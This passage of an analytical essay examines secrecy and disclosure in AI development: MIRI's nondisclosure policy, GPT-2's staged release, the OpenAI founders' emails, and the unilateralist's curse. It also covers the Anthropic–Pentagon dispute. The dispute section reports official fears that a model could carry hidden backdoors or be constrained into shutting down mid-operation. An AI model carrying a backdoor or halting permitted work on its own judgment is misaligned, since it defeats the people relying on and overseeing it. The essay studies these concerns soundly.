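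In 2021 and 2022, MIRI began to share more of its thinking, mainly its general outlook, through published conversations with other AI safety researchers and essays about why it considered the situation so dire. It announced a larger change in early 2024, when it said that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. The aim was to secure a halt to AI development, which it still calls for. MIRI said it had lost hope of a technical solution arriving in time, and that the public and policymakers had taken its warnings more seriously than it had expected. Neither reason is an admission that the secrecy had been a mistake. According to MIRI (2025), by the end of 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares had published a bestselling book, a communications team of about seven was building on it, and the organisation still supported a small amount of technical alignment research.

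The record does not show that secrecy ruined the programme. Research on hard problems usually fails, whether or not it is public, and MIRI was just as pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals that other groups had published. Nobody ran an open version of the same programme for comparison. Soares suggested three possible causes of the failure. If the problem was simply too hard, secrecy did not cause the failure. If the theory was flawed or badly carried out, secrecy may have contributed, because outside critics might have spotted the flaw or suggested a better way to carry the theory out.

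Soares had expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research significantly, but two years later MIRI said it had lost hope, partly because the research was moving too slowly. This counts mildly against the policy, though the research might have moved even more slowly in public. The policy was also meant to keep dangerous ideas away from AI developers, but no one can measure its success at this without knowing what the ideas were.

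Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios in 2018 that MIRI's policy was useful if only because it would generate data about its consequences. But the policy limited that data by hiding most of what one would need to evaluate it. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a post on a forum about doing good effectively, complained that for some research areas nobody really knew what MIRI had tried, what had failed, or why. This matters even for abandoned approaches, because other groups may unknowingly repeat them.

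### How donors judged work they could not see

MIRI published some research during these years, including new mathematical frameworks for describing agents and for reasoning when none of one's hypotheses is true. But in 2020 it warned that its public work was generally unrepresentative of its research as a whole. Donors therefore could not judge that research by the published papers alone.

In 2019, an analyst who reviewed AI safety organisations for donors each year accepted that secrecy might be necessary, and he did not want researchers to publish dangerous things too early for the sake of funding. But he thought donors could not give money to people just because they said they were doing good, since that would invite abuse. Outsiders cannot tell whether an organisation publishes nothing because its findings are dangerous, because it has none, because its staff enjoy believing that they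 have exciting secrets, or because it is doing something it does not want people to discover. He added that hiding the best work could make the whole field seem unproductive to people thinking of joining it.

A reader who supported MIRI replied that not much scrutiny had been lost, because very few outsiders had checked its research even when it was public. He had always judged MIRI by the quality of its general reasoning, and he found its annual reports credible because they admitted slow progress. Such admissions give some reason to trust the reports, since an organisation that wanted to exploit its donors' ignorance would be unlikely to tell them that its main project had largely failed. But the reports still depend on the honesty and self-knowledge of the people who write them, and MIRI reported this failure after three years of work.

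The feared loss of funding did not happen, at least at first. In 2020 MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy (a large funder of AI safety work), $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. It skipped its usual winter appeal that year and did not hold another formal fundraiser until 2025. A few large donors can evidently sustain an organisation whose work most people cannot assess. But the donors still face the problem of assessing that work, and only a small number of people judge whether the secrecy is worthwhile.

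### Secrecy between colleagues

MIRI's published policy concerned outsiders, but one detailed account, Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), describes secrecy among MIRI's own staff. (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a closely connected nonprofit.) Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and left after the secret projects had started but before MIRI announced the policy. The account is one person's recollection from several years later, and it is contested.

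According to Taylor, many researchers worked on secret projects that their colleagues knew almost nothing about. Staff were told not even to ask each other what they were working on, because a person with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. If this is accurate, secrecy within MIRI went further than the 2018 announcement suggests, only the executives could see the whole programme, and staff could not criticise projects they did not know about.

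Taylor also described being discouraged from publishing a blog post that estimated when advanced AI would arrive, on the grounds that a serious conversation about the subject in their community would bring AI sooner and so make it more dangerous. This treats a forecast as an idea hazard, but it is a weak example because a date contains no method and anybody can guess one. MIRI later changed its practice. In its 2024 strategy update, it published a poll of its researchers, whose median estimate was that AGI was nine years away.

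Readers disagreed about whether the internal rules were reasonable. One said such rules are routine in military and intelligence work, where even people with security clearances learn only what they need to know, and staff on some projects may not admit the projects exist. Another suspected that many researchers preferred a simple rule of silence to deciding in each conversation how much to say. A critic answered that the rule was compulsory and protected almost nothing, since staff could have said "I'm working on something secret" without revealing what it was, and knowing who had a secret project would not help anyone build AI. The critic took this as a sign that the real purpose was control. That does not follow, because a small organisation with no experience of secrecy might easily write a clumsy rule, but the practical objection is sound. Restricting access to dangerous details makes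 sense, but hiding the existence of the work from colleagues needs a stronger justification, because it excludes some of the people best able to notice a mistake.

### A more visible test: GPT-2

In February 2019, about three months after MIRI's announcement, OpenAI described GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. The smallest version had 124 million parameters, the adjustable values by which a model's size is measured. OpenAI released the version with 355 million parameters in May, the one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

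*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI did during the nine months. It gave four research institutions early access to the larger models, under legal agreements or through a secure interface, to study how extremists might use GPT-2, how easily it could fool readers, how biased it was and whether software could detect its writing. OpenAI also monitored online forums, where it found people discussing how to misuse the model. They showed little technical understanding, and OpenAI saw no significant attempts to do so. It could not rule out secret work by governments or sophisticated criminals.

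GPT-2 may have caused no visible harm because the delay gave people time to prepare, or because the model was not very dangerous. Independent replications support the second explanation. Two students at Brown University built and published a similar model in August, partly to prove that they could, so anyone with moderate skills had an alternative for some months before OpenAI released its largest version. Yet Solaiman and colleagues reported minimal misuse in November. A student in Munich also replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers, which suggests that OpenAI's example persuaded some people to be careful.

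The episode shows two weaknesses of partial secrecy. Once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released a small version, determined people could work out the rest, and the company acknowledged that it could no longer rely on obscurity. OpenAI also believed that press coverage of its announcement had prompted the discussion of misuse on forums. This is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, because OpenAI's explanation for withholding the model drew attention to its possible misuses. The discussion had declined by May.

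In return, outsiders could examine what OpenAI had done and disagree with it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the staged release set off a debate, but that some researchers still recommended the approach four years later. It also gives a less successful example. Before making its image generator Stable Diffusion public in 2022, Stability AI offered supervised access to it, and someone leaked the model 12 days later.

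### Whom does publication help?

The debate over GPT-2 led Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) to ask, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. Many of OpenAI's critics had borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker before making the flaw public. This works well because the maker can often fix the flaw completely within weeks and send the fix to every user over the internet, and because attackers may well find the flaw on their own.

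Shevlane and Dafoe examined what happens when those conditions do not hold. How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It most helps those in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who are skilled enough to apply an idea but not to discover it. A new scientific insight is most useful to experts who nearly had it themselves, while finished code helps those with less skill. How much a publication helps defenders depends on whether a solution exists and how much it costs to put in place.

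In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key and its lock. Locksmiths were furious. The only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems by hand all over the world. Publishing a uranium centrifuge design would favour attackers even more, since it would help a country build a bomb without helping anyone build a better shelter.

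Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI research often resembled these cases more than it resembled software. AI can imitate people, so its misuse tends to exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and it is hard to stop people trusting familiar voices. Detection software helps only if someone can afford to run it on every call, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. They tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

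Others still think the lessons of computer security apply to AI. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) recalls that security experts faced the same dilemma over tools that both criminals and dissidents can use. They overwhelmingly supported open research, because the functions that help criminals also protect other people and because nobody can reduce a harm without studying it. The disagreement is largely about whether a defence is available, which will vary between AI systems.

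Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon release the same thing. If every researcher reasons like this, nobody ever holds back. They recommended that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is useful advice, but it suits a whole field better than a single organisation, because a group that withholds a result while its competitors publish may suffer the drawbacks of secrecy without preventing any harm.

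Their analysis only partly fits MIRI's case. It covers deliberate misuse and leaves out the general benefits of science, while MIRI feared developers who meant no harm but were careless. An appendix suggests treating such developers much like attackers, except that the danger comes from a defect in the technology, so the best defence is to repair it. This difference matters a great deal for alignment research, which aims to supply that repair. Publishing an alignment method might help a careless developer make its AI more powerful, but it might also help make the AI safer, and withholding the method removes both possibilities.

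By MIRI's own account, the developers it feared had the skill to use its ideas but were not yet interested in them. Publishing in 2018 would therefore probably have done little harm and, for the same reason, little good. The danger would have come later, if the ideas became clear enough for others to want them. MIRI's main project failed before reaching that stage.

### Publication since 2024

AI companies have become more reluctant to publish since then, often for commercial reasons. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found some evidence that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report, based on accounts from seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the company had introduced stricter vetting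 of papers. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) added that the rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and were meant to keep a competitive advantage. A fixed embargo at least ends, while a policy of withholding results until someone can show that they are safe may continue indefinitely.

Two proposals from 2026 try to replace the choice between publishing and silence with a set of rules. One of them, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, recommends four levels of disclosure, which separate the evidence for a claim from the details that would help someone build a more powerful system. Exploratory work would face light requirements, and the full set would apply to claims that inform decisions about releasing or governing AI. MIRI's early research would have qualified for the lighter requirements. A group could still keep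 a dangerous method private, but it could not expect others to act on a safety claim without showing them the evidence.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* goes further and would take the decision away from the researchers. If governments agreed to restrict certain AI research, high-risk organisations would submit their results to an outside authority before publishing them. The United States has precedents for this. The Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear weapon design information secret by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block the publication of sensitive patent applications. Such a review could catch dangerous papers that the researchers thought harmless. It would not help with MIRI's problem, because a reviewer would find it just as hard as Soares did to guess what an abstract idea might lead to in ten years. It also would not reveal results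 that an organisation had never wanted to publish.

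## Keeping advanced AI from rivals and governments

MIRI wanted to keep its ideas away from anyone who might build AGI carelessly. OpenAI's founders meant to build AGI themselves, so their case for secrecy also needed the responsible-actor premise, the belief that they would handle it better than others. Their private emails show that they thought they would handle AGI better than Google, and that they later began to doubt whether they could trust one another with it.

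The emails became public through a lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman by Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor. The case went to trial in 2026. Each side wanted to publicise the emails that helped its case, and some passages are blacked out, so context may be missing. But the founders wrote to each other at the time, so the emails are better evidence of what they thought than anything they said later.

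### Someone other than Google

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the released messages, opens with an email from Altman to Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI".

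This does not explain why someone else would be safer. Altman addressed that a month later, when he proposed how to govern the project. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it was not obvious what that meant, five people would decide. He proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They would also keep discussing which work to make public. In November 2015, three weeks before OpenAI's launch, Altman planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. The founders were therefore planning for some secrecy before OpenAI existed.

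Musk worried most about Google's DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He offered no evidence for this description. In a later email, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote that they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

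### The plan to become less open

On 2 January 2016, a correspondent whose name is blacked out warned Musk that giving AI away would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. The message linked to a blog post about whether AI should be open. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied within the hour.

Sutskever's argument concerned a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump in an AI system's abilities that leaves no time to correct mistakes. If one happened, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would let an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware use OpenAI's work to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever concluded that it would make sense to become "less open" as AGI drew nearer. He said the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share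 the science". In the same sentence he added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

The argument is sound if both of its conditions hold, but Sutskever did not say how likely he thought that was. It fails if AI improves gradually, because other people then have time to notice a dangerous project and respond, or if safe AI is no harder to build, because publication then helps careful developers as much as careless ones. The argument also applies to very few people, since in 2016 hardly anyone outside the largest technology companies and a few governments had an overwhelming amount of hardware. OpenAI therefore had a safety reason to withhold information from a small group that included the competitor it had been founded to beat.

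Sutskever gave a safety reason for the future secrecy and a self-interested reason, recruitment, for the present openness, so his remark about recruitment does not prove that safety was a pretext. Other emails support what he said about recruitment. Musk wrote in December 2015 that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent, and Brockman had wanted its message to appeal to the researchers they hoped to hire.

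In a March 2024 blog post defending itself, OpenAI (2024) quoted this exchange to show that Musk had understood that the mission did not require giving AGI away. The quotation in the main text ends in an ellipsis just before the remark about recruitment.

### The founders' doubts about each other

By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing power, and that they needed a for-profit company to raise the money. They then had to decide who would control it. In *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, OpenAI (2024) reproduces the negotiation. Musk wanted most of the shares and the post of chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew, until he had about a quarter of the votes.

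On 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want such control, but the negotiation had persuaded them that it was extremely important to him. For example, he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They wrote that since Musk feared Hassabis could become a dictator, it made no sense to create a structure that would let Musk become one if he chose.

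In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever told Altman that they had not been able to trust his judgement fully, because his reasons for wanting the title of chief executive kept changing. They asked whether AGI was "truly [his] primary motivation" and how it connected to his political goals. They also criticised themselves for letting the prospect of a financial return within two or three years influence them, and for keeping quiet about their concerns for fear of losing their partners.

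Musk called the email the final straw and stopped funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, he admitted two days later to Shivon Zilis, a Musk associate who advised OpenAI, that he had lost a lot of trust with the email's two writers during the process.

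| Date | Who was worried | About whom | The worry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2015 | Altman | Google | It would build AGI first |
| February 2016 | Musk | DeepMind | One mind would rule the world |
| September 2017 | Brockman and Sutskever | Musk | He would never give up absolute control |
| September 2017 | Brockman and Sutskever | Altman | His real motives were unclear |

The fears in the table could all be justified, since all of these people might have been unsafe. But those who relied on the responsible-actor premise also assumed that they would be safer custodians of AGI than anyone else, and at least some of them must have been wrong. If Musk would be safer than everyone else, for example, then Hassabis cannot be safer than Musk. An outsider who heard only their assurances could not have told who was wrong, and the founders could not easily tell either, because people readily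 overrate their own fairness.

The September 2017 email also contains a better argument than the premise it attacks. Brockman and Sutskever proposed a structure in which nobody could become a dictator, rather than claiming that they would be safer dictators than Musk. Their proposal does not depend on anyone's character. But it limits how much secrecy the stakes can justify, because a few people who alone decide what everyone else may know about AGI already have some of the power that the structure was meant to prevent.

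In January 2018, four months later, Brockman was again confident in the group. He told Musk that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground", and that to keep it the company should try its best to remain a nonprofit and put more effort into safety. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. He also believed that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. This was a testable form of the responsible-actor premise, and the three years passed without a solution.

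### Private plans and public statements

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, Fortune (2015) quoted its announcement that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work". The announcement also said that the world needed a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for all above its own self-interest. The statement about publishing was true, even in light of Sutskever's email three weeks later. But a researcher who joined because of that statement would not have known that the leadership expected the openness to end, or that it valued openness partly as a way to recruit researchers.

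The founders partly disclosed the plan. In March 2016 a fact checker at Wired magazine asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted an answer, which Musk approved, explaining that giving research away seemed best for now, but that in the longer term it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that OpenAI would still give away all the benefits. The answer included every important point in Sutskever's email except the remark about recruitment.

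The OpenAI Charter made the plan official in the spring of 2018. Clark (2018) told a congressional committee on 18 April that OpenAI had recently published it. OpenAI expected to publish less, but foresaw a greater need to share research on safety, policy and standards. It also made the unusual promise that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI thus accepted that another group might be responsible enough to build AGI, but left itself to judge which groups qualify.

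OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 in 2023 was the change it had predicted in its Charter, although Sutskever ranked competition above safety as the reason. In the same interview with Vincent, he described OpenAI's earlier openness as a mistake: "Flat out, we were wrong." But in a 2016 email he had called that openness a temporary strategy that suited recruitment. He may have come to think that even temporary openness was unwise. Still, people who knew only the interview would have believed that OpenAI had changed its mind, when it had expected from its first month to publish less.

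| What OpenAI kept back | Who could have known to ask | Depth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The plan to publish less | The founders in January 2016, readers of the Charter from 2018 | Deep at first, then shallow |
| The use of openness for recruitment | The founders, until the emails came out in 2024 | Deep |
| The founders' doubts about Musk and Altman | The founders and a few advisers, until 2024 | Deep |
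| GPT-4's size, data and training method | Everyone, from the day of release | Shallow |

The safety argument best supports keeping a training method secret, and OpenAI openly acknowledged withholding its method. It hid the existence of other secrets, which concerned the motives and trustworthiness of the people in charge. This information would not have helped anyone build a dangerous system, but staff, donors and governments needed it to judge whether OpenAI was as responsible as the argument assumes.

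### DeepMind and its owner

DeepMind's founders also worried about who would control AGI. According to a 2019 article in *1843*, The Economist's magazine, they reached an agreement with Google before the 2014 sale that would put any AGI they created under the control of an ethics board. Google never named the board's members. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years seeking more independence from Google. One idea was a legal structure like those used by nonprofits, because DeepMind's leaders thought a single company should not control such powerful AI. DeepMind told its staff in spring 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

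If these reports are right, the people Musk suspected of wanting to rule the world were trying to limit their own parent company's power over AGI. He was unlikely to know this, because the negotiations were private. Google had ordinary commercial reasons for keeping them private, but this meant that DeepMind's rivals judged it without some of the best evidence of its intentions. The public also could not get much reassurance from an ethics board without knowing who was on it or whether it met.

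### Guarding algorithmic secrets from hostile states

OpenAI's founders also feared foreign governments. In July 2017 Musk forwarded his colleagues an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and suggested that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and proposed three stages: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, then a for-profit company that also built hardware, and finally a "government project" whose date he left open.

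Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this at length in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He distinguished a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from algorithmic secrets, the methods that let a company get more ability out of the same hardware. Stolen weights give a thief one model that will soon be out of date, but stolen methods let the thief keep building better ones and may help as much as having a computing cluster many times larger. Aschenbrenner thought American companies protected these methods so badly that China would soon have them. He also gave a safety reason for protecting them, which was that a country with a lead of a year or two could slow down at a dangerous moment, while a lead of a month or two would be too short.

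Theft is a real danger. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions. The company's executives told the staff and the board, but not the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to be a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

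The case supports better security, but it also counts against letting the company decide whether to disclose a breach. Telling the FBI would have revealed nothing useful to China, and the FBI was much better able than OpenAI to find out who the hacker worked for. A company that cites hostile states to justify secrecy has a particular duty to tell its own government when someone breaks in.

Secrecy against spies also has to cover employees, because they discuss methods all day. Organisations therefore tend to restrict access to projects internally and set rules about who may know what. MIRI's experience suggests that such rules can also keep information from people who might have noticed a mistake.

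### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In his third stage, Brockman assumed that a company and its government would want the same thing from AGI. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon tested that assumption. Anthropic publicly refused to let its AI model, Claude, be used for two purposes. It concealed nothing in this case, but the government feared what a company could hide inside a model.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that their terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. The Pentagon accepted these limits and gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while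 they were in force. It then demanded the right to "all lawful uses". On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's title for the defence secretary), gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created with saboteurs and spies in mind.

Dario Amodei had explained Anthropic's limits in an essay, a newspaper interview and a public statement, and he gave much the same reasons in his emails to the Pentagon. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control, and that lawmakers had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. His private and public arguments matched more closely than OpenAI's had in 2016.

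The government's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". Nobody can read a language model's weights the way a programmer reads code, so a buyer who tests the model cannot be sure of finding every tendency its maker trained into it.

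Two courts reached different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, concluding that the government was unlawfully punishing a critic. Lin found that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The limits existed only in the contract, and the Pentagon and outside firms tested every new version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin noted that Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude on the grounds that it was essential to national security, and that Michael had told Amodei "we are very close here" the day after the designation.

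On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The court applied a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange or control, and "deny" to mean decline to grant, so neither word requires a bad motive. The court did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

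Anthropic had argued that it had no back door or remote off switch. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reply that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI that stays "trapped in amber". A customer who needs regular upgrades therefore depends on the maker's choices indefinitely, even if the maker can never access an installed copy. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the prospect that an overly constrained model could shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

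Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought secrecy was essential to the offence. She read the law as aimed at subversive acts carried out by deception, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". At the hearing in May, she had said there was no evidence of malice, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law in the California case. The two courts differed more sharply over motive. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, while the appeals court held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department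 of War* listed it as ongoing in November.

The majority was right that a maker has lasting influence over its model, even if its intentions are good. The America First Policy Institute, the only outside group to file a brief for the government in the appeal, makes the same point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* and adds that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public. But every AI supplier trains its models, so this is a better argument for testing every supplier's models than for excluding the one supplier that declared its limits. The ruling may also discourage candour. Under the majority's definition, a company gets no credit for publishing its restrictions, and a competitor that trained in similar ones without mentioning them might go unnoticed.

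Both sides relied on a version of the responsible-actor premise, since Anthropic did not trust the government with two uses of Claude and officials did not trust the company to decide what those uses should be. Elected officials have a claim to authority over the armed forces that no company has, but the people who built and tested Claude had better information about what it can safely do. They stated their view openly, so courts and voters could weigh it.

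### Does secrecy slow the race or feed it?

The best defence of secrecy towards rivals is that unsafe actors exist and a lead over them provides time. Bostrom made this argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought openness was mostly good for society in the short term. But he argued that publishing science and source code around the time someone builds very advanced AI could bring competitors so close together that no one could win the race while using a safety method that caused any delay.

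Suppose that the leading developer is 12 months ahead and needs eight months to make its system safe. If it keeps its methods secret, it can do this work and still finish first. If it publishes them and its lead shrinks to three months, it has to choose between making the system safe and finishing first. Secrecy helps only if the leader uses the extra time for safety work, so this defence again depends on the responsible-actor premise.

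The best objection is that secrecy can also shorten the lead by frightening competitors into moving faster. OpenAI's emails show this happening. In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" within two or three years was likely to pass 10%. He could not see inside the company, and his rule was that "it is far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", so he concluded that OpenAI should do whatever it took to hire the best people and work with great urgency. If every developer follows the same rule, each will race against rivals it overestimates. In the example above, a rival alarmed by the leader's silence might work hard enough to cut the lead from 12 months to five, which is too short for the eight months of safety work.

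Boasting about funding can also give competitors who believe it more reason to hurry. Before OpenAI launched, Musk told his colleagues to announce a $1 billion commitment because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever others did not. OpenAI later said that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors.

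One well-known mathematical model, however, supports keeping progress private. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes several teams that each decide how much speed to give up for safety. The danger grows as teams learn more about one another's abilities, because a team that knows it is in a close race has the most to gain from cutting corners. But the teams in the model estimate their unseen rivals without bias, so the result may not hold for people who assume the worst about theirs, as Musk deliberately did.

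Between states, hidden progress may provoke conflict, which would be worse than a faster race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns against a government Manhattan Project for AI, roughly the kind that Altman's phrase suggests. It argues that rivals would act to stop one country gaining overwhelming power, and might sabotage the project or attack its data centres, which are too large to hide. It still recommends strong protection for model weights, mainly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue groups. These positions are consistent, because a state can guard the details of a weapon while letting its rivals see roughly how far the programme has got.

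In his paper, Bostrom similarly treated openness about methods, abilities, safety techniques and goals as separate questions. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good in both the short and the long run. By this standard, OpenAI had a poor case for keeping its founders' intentions private.

OpenAI's Charter promises to stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI. That promise also depends on this kind of openness, because OpenAI could keep it only if the other project let outsiders see how close it was and how carefully it was working. If the project hid both, OpenAI could not tell it apart from the rival OpenAI was founded to beat.

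## Why people misjudge whether they are the responsible ones

The founders of OpenAI distrusted one another's motives, but people can misjudge whether they should be the ones to act even when everyone's motives are good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why with a simple model. Each of several agents can take an action alone, and wants to do so only if it would do good on the whole. Nobody knows the action's true value, so each agent relies on an estimate. A harmful action will therefore go ahead if just one agent overestimates its value enough to think it beneficial, even if the others hold back.

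"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives the example of scientists working on an HIV vaccine who accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

### A worked example

Suppose an action is truly worth −1. Each agent's estimate is the true value plus a normally distributed random error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so the agents are fallible but unbiased.

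1. An agent acts if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error greater than +1. The probability of this, p, is about 16%.
2. The same agent holds back about 84% of the time.
3. If there are N agents with independent errors, all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^N. For five agents this is about 42%.
4. At least one of the five therefore acts about 58% of the time.

With ten agents the figure is 82%, and with twenty it is 97%. The agents who act sincerely believe that the action is worth about +0.5 on average, because only those with a large error in its favour go ahead. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

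The opposite happens when any one agent can block an action. Five agents who each have a veto would block an action worth +1 about 58% of the time. The table applies the same assumptions to five ways of deciding.

| Rule for five agents | Chance that an action worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that an action worth +1 goes ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone may act alone | 58% | Over 99% |
| One agent decides for all | 16% | 84% |
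| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All act on the average of their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Anyone may veto | Under 1% | 42% |

### Publishing a secret and acting in secret

When the disputed action is publication, the model supports restraint. If five labs discover the same dangerous method, any one of them can make it public. Something like this happened with the hydrogen bomb. Bostrom and colleagues recount that until the late 1970s only four governments were thought to know how it worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that secrecy let a small elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. A lab considering publishing a dangerous result should therefore ask whether others already have it and, if so, why they haven't published it.

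The same arithmetic is also a reason not to take a drastic step in secret. Five agents who average their estimates almost never carry out the harmful action, but they have to share their estimates to average them. An organisation that hides its plan cannot learn that four others considered the same step and rejected it. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that consulting them may mean revealing the information whose release is in dispute. That risk is a good reason to consult only a few people, in confidence, but it hardly justifies consulting nobody.

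The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced both decisions. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and this started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project because he concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated how likely the United States was to use the bomb offensively.

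The model assumes that an action has the same value whoever takes it, whereas the responsible-actor premise is that the value depends on who acts. But a similar problem arises when each group estimates how well it would do the job. If many groups consider building AGI and only the most confident go ahead, those that do will tend to be the ones that overrated their own care. This selection effect does not show that any particular company is careless.

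### The principle of conformity and its critics

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a principle of conformity. People who act for the common good in such a situation should become less willing to act alone (or to block others alone), by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They can do this in several ways, most obviously by sharing evidence and reasoning before deciding.

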